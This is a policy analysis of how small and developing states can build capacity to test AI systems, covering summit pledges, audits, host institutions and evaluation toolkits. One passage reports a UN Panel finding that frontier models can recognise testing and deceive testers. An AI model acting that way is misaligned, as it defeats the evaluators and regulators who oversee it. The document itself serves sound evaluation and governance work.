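On 16 July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China proposed the organisation a year earlier, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, but a treaty that creates an organisation mostly obliges states to belong to it. How much help members get will depend on the organisation's budget and work programme, which the reports of the signing don't mention.

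President Xi Jinping announced the more concrete part the next day. China will give developing countries 5,000 "opportunities" for AI training and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). It will also develop centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings of states, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI early-warning system for dangerous weather. Xinhua doesn't mention membership of the new organisation as a condition for the training.

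China's 5,000 places over five years would come to seven or eight a year for each of the 134 developing countries in the main UN negotiating bloc, if divided equally. That could be a lot for a small state, where two good testers would transform the health ministry. But a "training and seminars" opportunity could be a year's course in evaluation or two days of lectures on e-commerce, and both would count towards the 5,000. Xinhua's report doesn't specify subjects, course lengths, a budget or any way of reporting results. The centres are for applications, so they would mainly teach people to use AI. MAZU could save many lives, but receiving it doesn't teach a country how to check its forecasts.

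### American, British and European offers

The US offer is mainly a programme for selling American AI abroad. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a Brookings commentary, describes how the American AI Exports Program would let partner countries build their own AI services on US chips, cloud computing and models while keeping sensitive data inside their borders. The Commerce Department would integrate partner countries' leading AI firms into the export packages. Four US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help finance the purchases. A new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service, would help with deployment. The US standards agency is also working on security standards for AI agents, which other countries could presumably use.

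The package would bring a small state hardware and people faster than any summit text would. But it doesn't include training for the buyer's officials in how to test what they have bought, and a Tech Corps volunteer whose job is to get a chatbot running is in a poor position to advise the minister against using it.

Britain and the EU have a wider mix of programmes and no single main offer. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which is probably more useful than most of the declarations to someone who can code. No summit text obliges Britain to keep maintaining it. The EU's international digital strategy of June 2025 proposed a "Tech Business Offer" that combines public and private investment in partner countries' AI computing, networks and cybersecurity. This resembles the American approach but with European suppliers.

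### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's members set up an AI Safety Network in 2025, while Malaysia chaired the bloc. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a panel in New Delhi at which Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, explained the network's purpose. He wanted discussion of AI risks to outlast the governments that started it. He also wanted agencies that can enforce standards, so that the standards aren't merely "strong on paper", and enough expertise to anticipate the next generation of risks. He mentioned fraud, scams and deepfakes as immediate problems.

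This diagnosis is better than those in the summit declarations because it starts from institutions. A regional network is also practical because neighbours often face the same scams and sometimes share a language, so a test set in Malay would be useful in several countries. Singapore already has experienced testers, and its minister told the same panel that governments need practical testing tools as well as frameworks. But Gobind gave no budget, staff numbers or timetable. If the agencies are all short of testers, a network would let them share good practice but wouldn't fix the shortage.

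At the same panel, Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital and AI, suggested connecting developing countries with the red teams of large technology companies. That might be the quickest way for these countries to learn how attacks work, but the companies whose products need checking would also be teaching them what counts as a failure.

### The promises side by side

A dash in the table means that the text contains nothing specific. The last four rows are based on press reports and public statements, so a dash there means only that those accounts contained no detail.

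| Text or offer | Toolkit | Training | Mobility | Main verb | Who must act | Number | Deadline | Money | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Testing tools, as an agenda item | — | — | "Welcome" | Each signatory, for itself | — | — | — | — |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Evaluation datasets, testing guidelines | AI education, talent development | — | "Plan to share" | Signatories' AI safety institutes | — | — | — | — |
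| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Trusted AI Commons | Reskilling principles, workforce playbook | — | "Take note of", "recognize" | Nobody | — | — | — | — |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | Tests for under-represented languages | "Expertise", unspecified | — | "Collaborate" | 13 developers | — | — | — | Anonymised usage figures |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Shared public repository | — | — | "Agree to publish" | Signatories jointly | — | — | — | Non-sensitive test findings |
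| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | — | — | — | "Establish" | 29 founding states | — | — | — | — |
| China's training pledge, 2026 | — | Training and seminars, subject open | — | "Will provide" | China | 5,000 places | Five years | — | — |
| US export programme, 2026 | — | — | US volunteers working abroad | "Support" | US agencies | — | — | Export finance, no sum | — |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network, 2025 | — | Expertise, in general terms | — | "Institutionalise" | ASEAN members | — | — | — | — |

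The mobility column has only one entry, for sending Americans abroad to install AI. China's trainees may well travel to China, but Xinhua didn't report where the courses will take place. None of the nine offers the ministry's pharmacist a visa, a fellowship or a secondment to an institute where she could learn to test models.

The money column is almost as empty, and its only entry is finance for buying American products. Only China's pledge has both a number and a deadline, but it has no reporting requirement, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether the 5,000 places existed or who filled them. A complete promise would have to combine the subject matter of the New Delhi company commitments, a number and deadline like China's, and the Paris Call's duty to publish.

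### Did the move from safety to impact weaken safety?

Successive summit declarations have mentioned AI safety less. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's, which uses "secure" and "trusted" instead. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. On one reading, governments lost interest in dangerous models and made the summits more like trade fairs. Brookings calls the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

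The opposite reading is that the early summits discussed problems most countries couldn't act on. A government with no AI developers has little role in a meeting about pre-release tests, but it has to decide whether to put a chatbot in its clinics. The New Delhi summit dealt with adoption, local languages and access, and endorsements rose from 28 countries to 92. Brookings also argues that safety survived as practical work on testing and standards. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of resources for testing in the Global South, though the word "safety" then disappeared from the Declaration.

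The number of endorsers is weak evidence of the declaration's relevance. The United States endorsed it even though the US delegate in New Delhi said that his government "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". The declaration is probably popular in part because it requires so little of its endorsers.

But the word count is weak evidence of decline, at least for less-resourced countries. The Bletchley and Seoul texts mentioned safety often but offered those countries almost no help with it, including with the capacity to test AI. Pressure on frontier developers did weaken after Seoul, which is a loss for everyone, and the calls of September and November 2026 are attempts to restore it outside the summit series. New Delhi came closer to addressing testing capacity, with tests in neglected languages and a shared store of tools, but was just as vague about who would do the work.

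Because of the change, small states now have to follow two conversations, one about frontier risks and one about adoption. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could bring them together. Singh and colleagues suggest that it open talks on a shared scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to evaluation tools.

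### Do rival offers widen choice or create dependence?

A country with offers from several governments can bargain. If China offers training and the United States offers finance, the country can accept both or use one offer to negotiate better terms for the other. Countries that sign the New Delhi Declaration can still join the organisation in Shanghai. American officials seem to have noticed the competition, since in New Delhi they presented their exports as a route to other countries' "strategic autonomy".

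Some kinds of help create more dependence than others. Training creates little, because people take their skills home wherever the course was held. Open-source test software also creates little, provided someone local can maintain it. A national health service built on one supplier's chips, cloud and models creates much more. Moving it would mean paying for new systems and repeating the tests, and the supplier will know this when the contract comes up for renewal. Keeping the data inside the country protects patients' privacy but doesn't make it much cheaper to switch suppliers. The same would apply to Chinese or European systems. The recipient country therefore has real bargaining power, but loses most of it once it signs the contract.

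Brookings argues that most countries cannot become fully independent in AI. It recommends that governments map what they depend on, use several suppliers, and write compatibility between systems into their standards and purchasing rules. This is sensible, but the mapping and purchasing require specialists, and countries with too few of them are the most likely to accept a ready-made package.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila, who work with the Open Knowledge Foundation, a campaigner for freely shared technology, are more pessimistic. They fear that small countries will invest in open data and tools only to become a testing ground for large AI companies, which can take the results and give nothing back. Whether that happens depends a good deal on licences and on whether the companies contribute. Their stronger point is that the New Delhi Declaration is voluntary, while recent trade agreements, such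 as the one between the United States and Indonesia, require changes to law that favour free data flows and stronger protection of trade secrets, with no real commitment to transfer technology or capacity. Stronger trade secret rules could make it harder for the ministry's tester to get a model's documentation, so her government's AI officials may need to talk to its trade negotiators before they talk to any donor.

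## Working out what a country lacks and which institution will hold the capacity

Before accepting any of these offers, a government needs a list of what it lacks. Without one, the donor will decide what to send, and donors mostly offer what they already have. Drawing up the list takes four steps, none of which needs much money.

The first step is to list the AI systems already in use, which is hard. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector but mostly couldn't find out who runs them or whether they are still running. No other region of the Global South has a comparable list. An official could start from contracts and payments, then ask hospitals, schools and the police directly, because a free trial like the health ministry's chatbot produces no invoice.

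The second step is to rank the systems by the harm they could do. The number of users is a poor guide. A farming app with a million users may do less damage than a score used to decide which 5,000 families lose their benefits, particularly if the families can't see the score or appeal against it.

Next, the official lists by name who could test each system now. Often this will be only the vendor. The UN Panel noted in its July report that companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own technology, according to The Next Web (2026). Last, the official writes down what stops anyone else from testing the system: a missing skill, missing data, no legal power or no equipment. These gaps need different remedies, because training won't get a vendor to open its records.

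The finished list for the small state with the chatbot might look like this. The entries are invented, though auditors have examined similar systems elsewhere.

| System | Worst likely error | Who could test it now | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare eligibility score | A poor family loses its payments and never learns why | Only the vendor | Legal power to see the model and its records |
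| Patient chatbot | A dangerous dose | The vendor, in English | Data: local-language questions with agreed answers |
| Hospital alert for worsening patients | Nurses overlook someone who is dying | A hospital statistician, part-time | Skill in comparing errors by age and sex |
| Crop disease app | A farmer sprays the wrong chemical | The agricultural college | Equipment to run the app on thousands of photos |

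A missing skill is the easiest gap to overlook, because a bad system can still have excellent performance figures. In 2019 and 2020 the audit organisation Eticas, which published Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, examined a Latin American government's model that scores children for risk. The model draws on 280 variables and a dataset of 3.9 million children. Its headline result was 0.94 for the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks children across every possible cut-off (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). But local offices get alerts only for the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, and at that cut-off the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families.

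Such separations happen to about 3 children in 1,000. On these figures, the model would flag 50 children in every 1,000 and be right about two of them. That may be tolerable if an alert leads to help, but much less so if it leads to suspicion. The developers had tried predicting five outcomes and chose separation because the model predicted it best, although many abused children never enter a separation programme. Eticas concluded that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of the training data.

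To find all this, a tester needs to know statistics, see the outcome records and ask the developers why they chose their target, but a course can teach only the statistics.

### What a readiness assessment adds

Many governments start with a readiness assessment, a structured review of a country's laws, skills, data and institutions for governing AI. The best known is UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. It covers legal, social, economic, educational, scientific and technological readiness and ends in policy recommendations, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, which lists Ghana among the published cases. It centres on a long questionnaire that asks for statistics, such as the share of people online, and for judgements, such as whether the data protection law covers automated decisions. A local consultant or research team usually collects the answers with a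 government office and UNESCO staff.

The ITU also lists a six-month UNESCO programme in which officials from Africa and small island states work with a mentor to apply the method to problems in their own countries. This may be more useful to a small state than a consultant's report, because the official who learned to do the assessment still works there afterwards.

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, in 2023. The report's recommendations included updating the country's 1999 data protection law. In 2024 the government revised its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and Congress passed a new data protection law. It is hard to say how much of this the assessment caused, because the data protection bill had been before Congress since 2017.

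A readiness assessment can't show whether a particular system works. A country could have modern laws, fast internet and good universities while its hospitals run a model that works poorly for young women. Eticas found a similar problem in Brazil with Robot Laura, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be about to deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right 68 percent of the time for men and 39 percent for women, and it was most likely to underestimate the risk for younger women. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital, an amount of data that a small state could manage.

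Even in rich countries, the responsible institutions may exist without anyone checking the AI systems. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that 83 percent of member countries have a body responsible for public-sector AI governance, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment. UNESCO has a separate tool for assessing individual systems, the Ethical Impact Assessment, which the same six-month programme teaches. A ministry still needs the ranked list to decide which system to assess.

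### The UN Panel's three routes

The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on AI capacity-building in November 2026, just before the Bridgetown summit. Its main message is that a country doesn't need to develop frontier models. According to the summary in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. The Panel wants countries to choose based on the problem, the available resources and national priorities.

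Each route creates different work for a tester. A ministry that uses a company's chatbot depends on the company for access, documentation and notice of changes. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* quotes the Panel's warning that a country relying on foreign models risks "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". If the ministry uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, it can keep one version and test it as often as it likes, but it becomes responsible for the safeguards. A country that builds its own model has full access but has to do all the work itself.

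The Panel found that, of the things a country can invest in, data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. This isn't surprising, because a minister can hold an opening ceremony for a data centre but not for 800 patient questions that local doctors have checked. The questions would probably stay useful for longer than the computers, though, because the ministry could use them to test this year's chatbot, next year's version and a competitor's. The Panel also says that a country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

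*联合国小组：开发前沿模型并非获得AI能力唯一路径* (卢, 2026), a Chinese-language report, contains the most useful finding for safety. A UN panel judged that building the ability to evaluate AI systems is the cheapest strategy and the one with the most leverage. Local test sets can reveal failures that international vendors haven't noticed, which gives a government grounds to negotiate, demand changes or refuse the system. The tests become more valuable when countries in a region share them.

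The UN Innovation Network (UNIN)'s *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* gives examples from several regions, including national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources. Morocco World News made its own comparison with Morocco's roadmap, which Boechat describes as aiming to train and certify 200,000 "AI talents" by 2030. The Panel's caution that training numbers give only partial information applies here, because the target doesn't show how many of the 200,000 could test a medical chatbot.

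The Panel is probably too optimistic in suggesting that countries can avoid many AI risks by developing narrower systems or adapting open models, with guardrails on any frontier models they use. This approach would avoid some risks, including part of their dependence on a foreign supplier. But the child-welfare model and Robot Laura were both narrow systems, and both had serious faults that came to light only when outsiders examined them.

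### Five components of an assurance system

A list of gaps still has to become a working system. Dias sets out five components of one for AI assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system can be trusted and communicating the result:

- **What to assure.** A national risk assessment sets the priorities. In Southeast Asia these might start with AI-assisted scams, while Pacific island states worry more about environmental effects and control over indigenous data.
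- **How to assure it.** The country chooses methods that suit the system and the budget, such as evaluation, audit or certification.
- **Capacity to assure.** This covers AI literacy, infrastructure, specialist skills and lasting funding.
- **Criteria.** Rules, norms or technical standards define what counts as a pass. A widely used test for bias leaves out caste, for instance, so a model could pass it and still be unfair in India.
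- **International cooperation.** Countries share knowledge, pool resources and seek more influence over global standards.

Donors mostly offer help with capacity and cooperation. A country that hasn't decided what to check, or what would count as failure, will struggle to say which course it wants. A health ministry, for example, should decide how many wrong doses it would tolerate from an AI system before it sends staff abroad to learn how to measure them.

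Dias also lists time among the scarce resources, because mapping the risks and building the tests can take several months or more. She suggests starting with easier tasks such as organisational assurance, which examines a company's procedures instead of its model. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it can give false comfort, because a company could pass such a check and its chatbot could still give the wrong dose. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, covers an organisation's processes and documentation.

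### Frontier models or the systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new AI institutions overlook welfare, health and credit systems. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. None of the audits they found in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean had been fully published. AI safety institutes in rich countries also overlook these systems, but those countries have other kinds of scrutiny. Britain, for example, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

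They blame a lack of funding more than a lack of ability. They think testers will appear once someone requires tests and pays for them, and that the development banks and foundations that fund many of the systems could do both. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, of which less than 0.5% is for oversight.

The audit count is probably too low, since it depends on what people publish, and clients never released two of Eticas's own audits. Eticas also has an interest in funders paying for more audits. Still, even five times as many audits would be few compared with the 234 known systems in Latin America alone. The funding argument is also a little too simple, because a country that pays a foreign auditor this year will have to pay one again next year if no local person learns the work.

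The opposing case is that frontier risks reach these countries too. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue that safety rules made without African evidence will miss African problems. One of their examples is a self-described youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles intended to influence Ghana's presidential election. This example only weakly supports testing frontier models, because writing partisan comments doesn't require an advanced model, and OpenAI itself found and banned the accounts.

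The limits of the inventory provide better arguments. The AI agent that hacked the Barbadian bank wouldn't have been on any list of systems in use in Barbados. The health chatbot would be on its ministry's list, but it runs on a large model whose flaws it can inherit. Frontier models are also hard for one institution to test alone. According to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, the UN Panel found that such models can recognise when they are being tested and deceive the testers. The Panel also said that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. One tester in a health ministry can't do much about either problem, but a group of institutes might.

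A small country therefore needs some of both, but not in equal amounts. Its own testers should concentrate on the systems used within the country, because nobody else is likely to test them. It can mostly rely on other countries' findings about frontier models, provided it has someone who can understand those findings and ask for tests that matter locally.

### Kenya and the Global South network

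Kenya gets access to frontier testing through the international network of AI safety institutes. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in New Delhi that Kenya was the only member from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members and include Singapore as a second from the Global South. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, so Thigo's count is fairer, at least in terms of wealth.

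A government can evidently join the network before it has an AI safety institute, as Kenya did. Segun and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute, and that only 26.8 percent of the African states with data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Membership gives Kenya contacts and a voice, but it doesn't supply people to test AI systems in places such as Kenyan hospitals.

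Thigo was speaking on 20 February 2026 at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The network's founders are research and civil society organisations, including ITS Rio in Brazil and, in India, Digital Futures Lab and a centre at the technology institute IIT Madras. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that groups close to users can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

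The network announced five projects for its first year: joint language tests, a classification of harms to women for use in incident reports, guidelines for government purchasing, methods for evaluating AI's effects on jobs, and an evaluation of AI tools for doctors. The purchasing guidelines and the medical evaluation are close to what the health ministry needs, and it can read them without membership of an intergovernmental network. But Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the launch audience that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and the research network can't impose one because it has no legal power over vendors.

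At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and that he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. Coordination matters for a country with two testers because nobody is left to test the chatbot if both spend their time at network meetings.

### Choosing the host institution

Some networks ask governments to nominate an institution, which can force the choice of a host before anyone has thought about it. Governments should choose the host deliberately, not default to whichever office answered the request. Fourteen countries, including Kenya, Rwanda and Trinidad and Tobago, have already named institutions for a capacity-building network that Saudi Arabia and Kenya called for at the UN, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

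| Possible host | Main strength | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institute | Full-time specialists; recognition abroad | Needs a new budget and often a new law | Larger countries that already have several testers |
| Existing regulator | Can often demand records or block a product | Few technical staff; usually one sector | Small countries with a few high-risk systems |
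| University | Has researchers and can train more | Can't compel access; relies on grants | Doing the technical work for a regulator |
| Shared regional body | Pools specialists and test data | No authority inside member states; slow to set up | Neighbours with common languages and vendors |

Legal power matters because people who run AI systems can refuse to cooperate. Amnesty International tried to audit a data-matching system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access, so it had to publish its method instead of results. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups went to court over the city's facial recognition system, which the law allowed only for finding fugitives. Examinations the court ordered in 2022 showed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. A regulator with a right to inspect could have asked for those records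 without a lawsuit.

Universities have assessed AI systems without such powers. GobLab, at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021, working with the agencies that use them. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system for predicting teenage pregnancy by reconstructing its method from published documents, and found that the developers had contaminated the training data. But GobLab's approach requires a willing agency, and the Buenos Aires laboratory's approach requires a developer that has published its method.

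Of the institutions that could hold the capacity, a national AI safety institute would probably find it easiest to work with foreign counterparts. But if its founders copied those counterparts' mandates, the country would get a second-rate frontier laboratory and still have nobody checking the AI used in its welfare system. In a very small state, the institute would also compete with the regulator for the same two or three qualified people.

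Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system that includes tests in at least 25 African languages. Shared tests are the strongest argument for a regional body, because neighbouring countries often buy the same products. But an African institute couldn't order a company in Malawi to hand over its records, and Malawi's health ministry can't wait for dozens of governments to agree on where to base it.

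For the state with the chatbot, the best host is probably the medicines regulator, if it has one. Its staff already know how to judge evidence about doses and refuse a product. The regulator could create two permanent posts, pay a local university for the more demanding technical work, and take its test data from a regional body when one exists. This works only if the regulator has its own funding and doesn't answer to the minister who accepted the chatbot. If either condition isn't met, a university with a long contract and a written right of access would be safer.

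The government should give whichever body it chooses the right to publish its findings. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare model in March 2020, with a full set of recommended repairs. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, and Eticas assumes the model is still scoring children.

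## Choosing and adapting a safety toolkit

Suppose the medicines regulator in the small state takes on the testing and hires two testers, and a donor then offers them a safety toolkit. In an international text, "toolkit" could mean anything from working software to a PDF of advice, so the regulator should first ask what this one does.

| Job | Example | What the regulator would get | What it would still lack |
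|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests and keep the results | Inspect; Project Moonshot | A program that questions the chatbot, then stores and scores the replies | Questions in the local language |
| Supply test questions | AILuminate | A grade on general hazards | Any check on whether doses are right |
| Catch harmful content during use | ROOST's tools | Rules and review queues for messages | A measure of how often the chatbot is wrong |
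| Organise decisions about risk | NIST's playbook | Questions for staff and vendors to answer in writing | Test results |
| Advise officials on policy | AI Playbook for Small States | Other governments' experience | Anything that runs |

### What the main tools do

Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Each test has a dataset of questions, usually with agreed answers. A "solver" puts the questions to the model and can continue the conversation over several turns. A "scorer" marks each reply by matching it against the agreed answer or having a second model grade it. The UK AI Security Institute's official documentation, *Inspect*, also shows a viewer for looking through the results.

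By version 0.3.225, Inspect came with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute. They include most of the tests that frontier developers commonly report, so the regulator could rerun a test that a vendor cites. To test a model in the local language, someone would still need to write the questions.

Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, does a similar job but also suits people who write little code. It combines standard tests with red-teaming, and the foundation intends it for compliance teams and the owners of AI systems as well as developers. The foundation has since joined it to a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models, such as the health chatbot. The foundation's older AI Verify toolkit tests prediction models that work on tables or images, so it would suit the state's welfare score better.

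AILuminate is a set of test prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that leading AI companies fund to maintain shared tests. Version 1.0, from December 2024, had more than 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. MLCommons keeps half of them secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. Automatic evaluators judge the replies, and each system gets one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. One category covers medical advice, but it mainly tests whether the chatbot gives advice without telling the user to consult a professional. A chatbot could presumably pass even if it recommended three times the right dose of paracetamol, as long as it added that the patient should see a doctor.

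ROOST, a non-profit that launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, makes free tools for platforms that have to deal with abusive content. Its Osprey software, which the chat company Discord first built, checks each event, such as a message or a new account, against rules that the platform's staff write. Its Coop software gives human moderators a queue of cases to decide. The chatbot's operator could use tools like these to send any message about an overdose straight to a nurse. These tools would reduce harm day to day, but the regulator would still need a separate test to measure how often the chatbot gets doses wrong.

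The playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework contains suggested actions and questions for an organisation to answer in writing. One question is who is responsible for "maintaining, re-verifying, monitoring, and updating this AI once deployed", and another is what the organisation has done to improve the quality of its data. The regulator could send these questions to the vendor and the ministry, treat a vague answer as a finding, and have confident answers tested before relying on them.

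Singapore and Rwanda introduced the AI Playbook for Small States at the UN in September 2024. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* describes it as an anthology of practices from members of the Digital Forum of Small States. The playbook addresses shortages of funding, data and specialists, and the difficulty of spreading costs over a small domestic market. It would help an official draft a strategy or find a counterpart abroad who has faced the same problem. According to Human Resources Online, the playbook was meant to evolve as members gained experience, but no later edition seems to have appeared, and advice from 2024 is already old for a government deciding how to handle AI agents.

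### One evaluation run

A test of the health chatbot might use 300 questions, for example, but the right number depends on how rare the dangerous errors are.

The tester first writes down exactly which system she is testing. Patients will use a product made up of a model, the vendor's hidden instructions to it, and perhaps some filters and a library of medical documents. Testing the bare model would be easier, because its developer probably sells direct access, but she would miss any mistake in the vendor's instructions. She records the version and the date. She also gets written permission, because a vendor's terms of use may forbid automated questioning.

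Next she loads the test set. This can be a spreadsheet with a question in one column, the agreed answer in another, and scoring notes in a third, such as the highest safe dose for a child of a given weight. She runs ten questions first to catch problems like garbled characters or a login that expires after five minutes.

The program then sends every question three times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. That makes 900 replies. If each reply takes 500 tokens (the word fragments that companies bill for) and a million tokens cost $10, the bill is $4.50. A laptop is enough, since the chatbot runs on the vendor's computers. To use Inspect, somebody would have to write a short piece of Python code to connect it to the vendor's product. If the vendor offers only a web page, a good way to start is to have an assistant paste in each of the 300 questions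 once, which takes ten hours at two minutes each.

A second AI model compares each reply with the agreed answer and marks it safe or dangerous. Suppose it marks 90 replies dangerous and 810 safe. Two clinicians then read all 90, plus 100 picked at random from the 810, without seeing each other's marks. If they find four dangerous replies among those 100, the model has probably missed about 32 in total, and they should read the other 710. If the clinicians often disagree, the scoring guide is unclear and needs rewriting before anyone trusts the result.

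The write-up should fit on two pages, because a procurement officer has to act on it. It should give the version tested, the number of dangerous replies and the worst examples in full. It should also recommend accepting the chatbot, demanding changes or refusing it. The full record of questions and replies goes in an annex. The vendor can correct factual errors in the draft but shouldn't have a veto over the findings.

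These are rough estimates of what each step would take:

| Step | Staff | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the system | Tester and lawyer, two days | None | Contract, version number, permission to test |
| Load the test set | Tester, one day, after clinicians have spent several weeks agreeing the answers | Laptop | A few trial queries |
| Collect replies | Tester, one day | Laptop and internet connection | Test account that allows 900 queries |
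| Score them | Tester, one day | Laptop and paid use of a second model | Stored replies only |
| Review by hand | Two clinicians, about ten hours each | None | Stored replies only |
| Write up | Tester and senior official, one week | None | Vendor's answers to questions |

Most of the cost of using a toolkit is staff time, and most of that time goes into agreeing on the answers. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities takes much more work. The UK AI Security Institute released a separate guide to its methods for that testing, which it describes in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A regulator with one chatbot to check can ignore most of that guide.

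### The Trusted AI Commons

The Framework for the Trusted AI Commons, from the New Delhi summit, is meant to put tools like these in one place for countries with few resources. The framework, as quoted by CPPR, an Indian think tank, states that governments broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but have "limited mechanisms for implementation" and uneven access to technical support. The commons is an open collection of evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. Countries can choose the tools they want and adapt them to their own rules.

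The collection is "federated", which presumably means that tools can stay on their owners' sites while the Commons links to them. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteer networks contribute the resources. The secretariat would therefore maintain the list and leave the upkeep of each tool to whoever made it. In early 2026 the OECD, the British institute, Mozilla, ROOST and others invited practitioners and researchers worldwide to submit open-source tools by 31 March, partly to help shape the Commons.

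The Commons doesn't appear to have been operating by early December 2026. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group that designed it, said in a June podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), that the organisers had started gathering resources and would announce the repository soon. He also said that the Commons hadn't received enough money to develop anything itself, so for now it would make other people's work easier to find. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea, he said, but supporting a free list of tools requires very little of a company.

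CPPR counts 22 countries and UNICEF as endorsers, including Brazil, Nigeria and Britain but not the United States. Carnegie India, which produced the podcast, gives the same figure of 22 countries for the working group's other product, a guidance note on AI governance. The two documents may share a list of endorsers, or one of the counts may be wrong.

*What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) describes two earlier Indian projects of this kind, a repository for digital public infrastructure and a proposed UN portal on cybersecurity, and calls the results so far "relatively modest". Basu thinks India likes such projects because they raise its standing among developing countries without forcing it to take sides. That motive is no reason for a tester to avoid a good tool, but it adds to the doubts about upkeep, since India gets most of the diplomatic credit at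 the launch.

Basu's more serious objection is that a list of good practices doesn't pay anyone to develop new ones. Like the Global AI Impact Commons, this commons should also record faults, such as the languages in which a test gives unreliable scores. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) looks to the UN to turn summit outcomes into action through the Global Digital Compact. That might give the Commons a wider membership, but the UN process is short of money too.

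Testers can use the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which sorts tools by type, origin and scope. New entries were still appearing in November 2026, including a tool that grades the security of the connectors AI agents use to reach outside data. Ravindran says the OECD has also agreed to highlight resources from the Commons. A regulator can use listings in either place to find possible tools, but somebody still has to try them.

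### How to choose

Licences are the easiest thing to check. Inspect has an MIT licence, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, and Moonshot has an Apache 2.0 licence. Both let anyone use, change and redistribute the software for free, so a local firm could take over maintenance if the original team stopped. The test questions often have a separate licence, and if it allows only non-commercial use, the regulator might not be able to hire a company to run the test.

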